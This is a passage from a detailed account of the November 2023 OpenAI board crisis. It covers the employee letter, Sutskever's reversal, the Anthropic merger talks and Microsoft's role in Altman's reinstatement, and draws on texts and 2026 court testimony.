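Altman's plan for a new company was already public, and The Verge wrote that the employees who quit would "assuredly" follow him into it. That night Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company was optimistic about Altman's return. A second 5 p.m. deadline passed on Sunday without a deal.

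Murati was meanwhile working against the directors who had promoted her. On the Sunday, The Verge's *The deal to bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI* quoted a Bloomberg report that she was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman in some role while the directors looked for her replacement. The 78 text messages she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours support this. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that Murati told Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to "a configuration", presumably a new set of directors. He and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it didn't work and that they needed to prepare "plan b". Altman didn't say what plan B was, but Microsoft's lawyers had been ready to register the new subsidiary since the night before.

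Altman also offered to walk away if that would help. Murati answered that the directors were convinced he had to go and wanted a new chief executive that night. She called their choice, Shear, a "rando twitch guy". In a statement on Sunday, the directors stood by the firing as "the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission.

Field puts the gloomiest part of this exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. That can't be California time if Murati was still breaking the news about Shear, because The Verge had reported his appointment at 9:21 p.m. on Sunday. The timestamps may be in Universal Time, which would make it 6:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco. In the same thread, Altman asked whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter, so some version of the letter probably existed before Nadella announced the Microsoft offer shortly before midnight.

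### The letter and Sutskever's reversal

The employee letter became public on Monday 20 November. The signatories wrote that the board's handling of the firing had "undermined our mission and company", and they also objected to its replacement of Murati. They said they would quit, and might join the new Microsoft subsidiary, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed first. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported more than 500 names that morning, and Fortune (2023) reported more than 700 later that day. By the time of the agreement, 738 out of 770 had signed, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman makes triumphant return to OpenAI after days of chaos*.

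Many OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relayed a Business Insider report in which current and former employees said they found Microsoft bureaucratic and feared losing money by moving there. Shontell also wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture investors had helped draft the letter. She gave no source, but if she was right, the letter was partly an investors' campaign.

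Still, the directors could hardly assume that the employees' threat to leave was a bluff. Microsoft had publicly promised them jobs, and Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. On Monday, Murati asked Nadella to publicly support the team because she worried that researchers would otherwise go to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Even employees who preferred to stay at OpenAI might well have left once their colleagues had gone.

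Sutskever signed too, four days after voting to fire Altman. Fortune (2023) quoted his statement that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions and would do everything he could "to reunite the company". Murati texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign. When he asked, "For real this time?", she gave Sutskever's signature as her reason.

In court in May 2026, Sutskever said he had changed his position on Altman to save OpenAI, because "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He did not withdraw what he had told the board about Altman's honesty. He had misjudged how the staff would react, and said in sworn testimony before the trial that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

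It is less clear how much Microsoft's offer influenced Sutskever. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and at first did not know about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff. He presumably knew by the time he signed the letter, since it named Microsoft as the place the signatories might go. He also had a large stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, but he testified before the trial that losing it had not worried him that Saturday.

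Reporters disagree about what Sutskever meant in his testimony by a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate long pass at the end of a game. Piedmont Exedra reported that he used the phrase when a lawyer asked why he had reversed himself, and Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* also tied it to his call for Altman's reinstatement. But a summary of KQED's *OpenAI's "Hail Mary"* applies it to the firing, and Wang wrote only that he had described "the situation" that way. Only the court transcript could settle the question, but he more likely meant the reinstatement, because Piedmont Exedra's reporter gives the question that prompted the answer. The phrase also fits the reinstatement better because Sutskever had considered removing Altman for a year and had a majority when he did it, whereas on the Monday he was asking colleagues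 to undo a decision they had reaffirmed the night before.

Sutskever now supported Altman's return, but his vote alone was not enough. Four directors remained, so he needed two of D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley to join him for a majority of three.

### What the order of events can and cannot prove

The board refused to reinstate Altman over the weekend, while newspapers were reporting the plan for a new company and employees were threatening to quit. It agreed to take him back only after Microsoft had made its offer and nearly all the staff had signed the letter. At the very least, the prospect of an independent company under Altman was not enough to make the directors reinstate him by Sunday night.

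The Microsoft offer may not have been what changed the directors' minds. Shear's appointment, Nadella's announcement, the letter and Sutskever's reversal all came within less than a day, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. Many employees might have signed the letter out of anger at Shear's appointment even if Microsoft had offered nothing. Pressure also builds up over time, so a board that could withstand two days of resignations and hostile headlines might have given in on the fifth day anyway. And the directors had opened talks on Saturday morning, before Microsoft had said anything publicly about jobs, so something was already making them reconsider.

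The directors' testimony is therefore more useful than the sequence of events, and Toner's is the most direct. She testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Luciano-Adams reported that she said the offer made the employees' threat to leave together much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

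Toner's reference to the mission helps explain why Microsoft's offer could succeed where earlier threats had failed. When Altman asked about sending the letter, Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just didn't want Altman's "hand on agi". Sutskever testified that when executives told the directors that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and so go against its mission, Toner answered that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. If the staff had scattered, OpenAI might have collapsed, but no other company would have had its whole team. Microsoft was offering to take the team intact, with a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, and no nonprofit board would have controlled the result. A director who preferred no OpenAI to an unsafe one therefore had much less reason to let the company fail. This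 reasoning fits Toner's words well, but it is an inference, because she did not spell it out in the reported testimony.

A start-up posed some of the same danger because it too could have gathered Altman's colleagues outside the board's control, but it lacked Microsoft's resources. In her reported remarks, Toner discussed Microsoft's offer and did not mention a start-up.

Her account calls for some caution, because she was explaining, more than two years later, why she had reversed a decision she still defended. It is easier to blame pressure from a giant company than to admit a mistake. But she was not a defendant, and the outside directors held no equity in OpenAI, according to The Verge. Murati's messages from that weekend also support her claim that the threat of mass resignations had not changed the board's position before Microsoft's announcement.

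The other two votes are harder to explain. McCauley also testified by video, but Field and Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* covers her complaint about a "culture of lying" at OpenAI without giving her reasons for agreeing to Altman's return. D'Angelo's motives are known only second-hand. Altman's texts show D'Angelo looking for a compromise by Sunday, before the offer and the letter were public. On Monday, Shontell named him as the director most likely to change sides next, partly because she assumed his Silicon Valley peers were pressing him. He may have needed less persuading than Toner did.

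### The attempt to merge with Anthropic

The directors also looked for ways to keep OpenAI going without Altman. They discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival laboratory that Dario and Daniela Amodei had founded after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic would have taken over the leadership, and the directors considered making Dario Amodei chief executive. Field and Lopatto reported that Toner told the court she had thought the idea worth considering "among our set of difficult options".

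Sutskever said the talks took place on the Saturday or Sunday, but he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. He recalled a call with both Amodeis in which Anthropic's side was enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and he said the talks ended very quickly. He opposed a merger, but recalled that his colleagues were more supportive, Toner most of all.

The talks suggest that the directors refused on Sunday partly because they had another leader to turn to. Anthropic had dropped out by then or soon afterwards, which left Shear. If most of the staff went to Microsoft, he would have had almost nobody to lead, and OpenAI would have had little to offer a merger partner.

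### Money, lawsuits and Microsoft's influence

Investors also wanted the board to give way. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Thrive Capital led a group that had urged the directors to step down. On Monday, Fortune reported that some venture firms were exploring legal action against the board, according to two people with direct knowledge, who did not say what the firms would allege. The firms had few options because they had no control over the company. The threat of a lawsuit can still frighten individual directors, but neither Toner nor Sutskever is reported to have given it as a reason for backing down.

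The venture firms' other source of leverage had been that they could fund Altman themselves. Shontell noted that Microsoft's announcement removed that option, because the firms could not invest in him and Brockman while the two men worked at Microsoft. The offer therefore made the new-company plan less useful to the firms and gave them a stronger reason to restore Altman to OpenAI, where they had already invested.

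The threat to the tender offer put pressure on the board mainly through the staff. Shontell reported that the sale was due to close at the beginning of December, that the buyers had not yet wired the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Employees could try to protect the sale by signing a letter that might bring him back, and they risked little while Microsoft was promising them jobs. This probably helped the signatures come quickly, though its effect can't be separated from that of loyalty to Altman or anger at the directors. The three outside directors had no shares to sell, so the sale mattered to them only because it mattered to the employees they needed to keep.

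Microsoft could also have threatened to restrict OpenAI's computing power, which might have worked faster than anything else. But none of the testimony or messages described here includes such a threat, and Nadella had repeatedly promised to keep supporting OpenAI.

Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. Wang reported that Nadella described Microsoft's part as an effort to stabilise OpenAI, whereas Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called him "instrumental" in Altman's return. The denial may be literally true, but Altman's texts show that he and Nadella jointly rejected D'Angelo's proposed configuration on Sunday, so Nadella was already helping to set the conditions for a return. He also didn't need to demand anything once he had offered to hire the whole company. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concluded that same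 week that the job guarantee had forced the board to take Altman back. Toner's later testimony largely supports this.

Murati has continued to say that OpenAI was close to collapse. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), she told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. That is a reasonable judgement, given the 738 signatures on the letter, but she was also defending her own conduct. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then led the campaign to restore him. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind". If Murati had publicly backed the firing, fewer people might have threatened to leave.

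### The terms of the return

By Tuesday the argument was mostly about who would sit on the new board. Shear was talking to the remaining directors while Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith by text. GeekWire describes messages in which Nadella asked whether the plan was still a board of Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary, one other person "and you three". This evidently meant five members, including Altman.

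Altman asked whether one candidate would be acceptable to Nadella, who answered "No". Scott gave a "strong strong no" to another candidate, or possibly the same one. The public version of the messages omits the names of people who did not get seats, so Microsoft's objections to them are unknown. Nadella testified that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he did not think safety was the problem.

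Nadella's influence over the choice of directors was limited, and Microsoft seems to have been more successful at blocking candidates than at getting them appointed. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, but he called their input suggestions. Of the 14 names Microsoft put forward, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, joined the board, and she did so later, Lopatto noted in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

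Altman eventually proposed a board of three: Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Altman would be chief executive again, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the firing. Smith thought this was too risky because Summers, whom he called "so mercurial", would decide Altman's future. Altman replied that the arrangement was "bullshit" but he would accept it to save the company, and asked whether Microsoft could accept it too. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

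OpenAI announced the agreement late that night, at first only "in principle". Taylor became chairman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Brockman came back to the company.

Altman conceded more than the popular story of a total victory suggests. Neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat, one of the directors who had fired him stayed, and he agreed to an investigation that could in theory have led to his removal again. On Saturday, according to the source close to him, the whole board had been prepared to resign. The employee letter had also demanded that the whole board resign. If the source's account is right, the directors got somewhat better terms for the nonprofit by holding out, although three of the four lost their seats.

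OpenAI announced on 29 November that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024.
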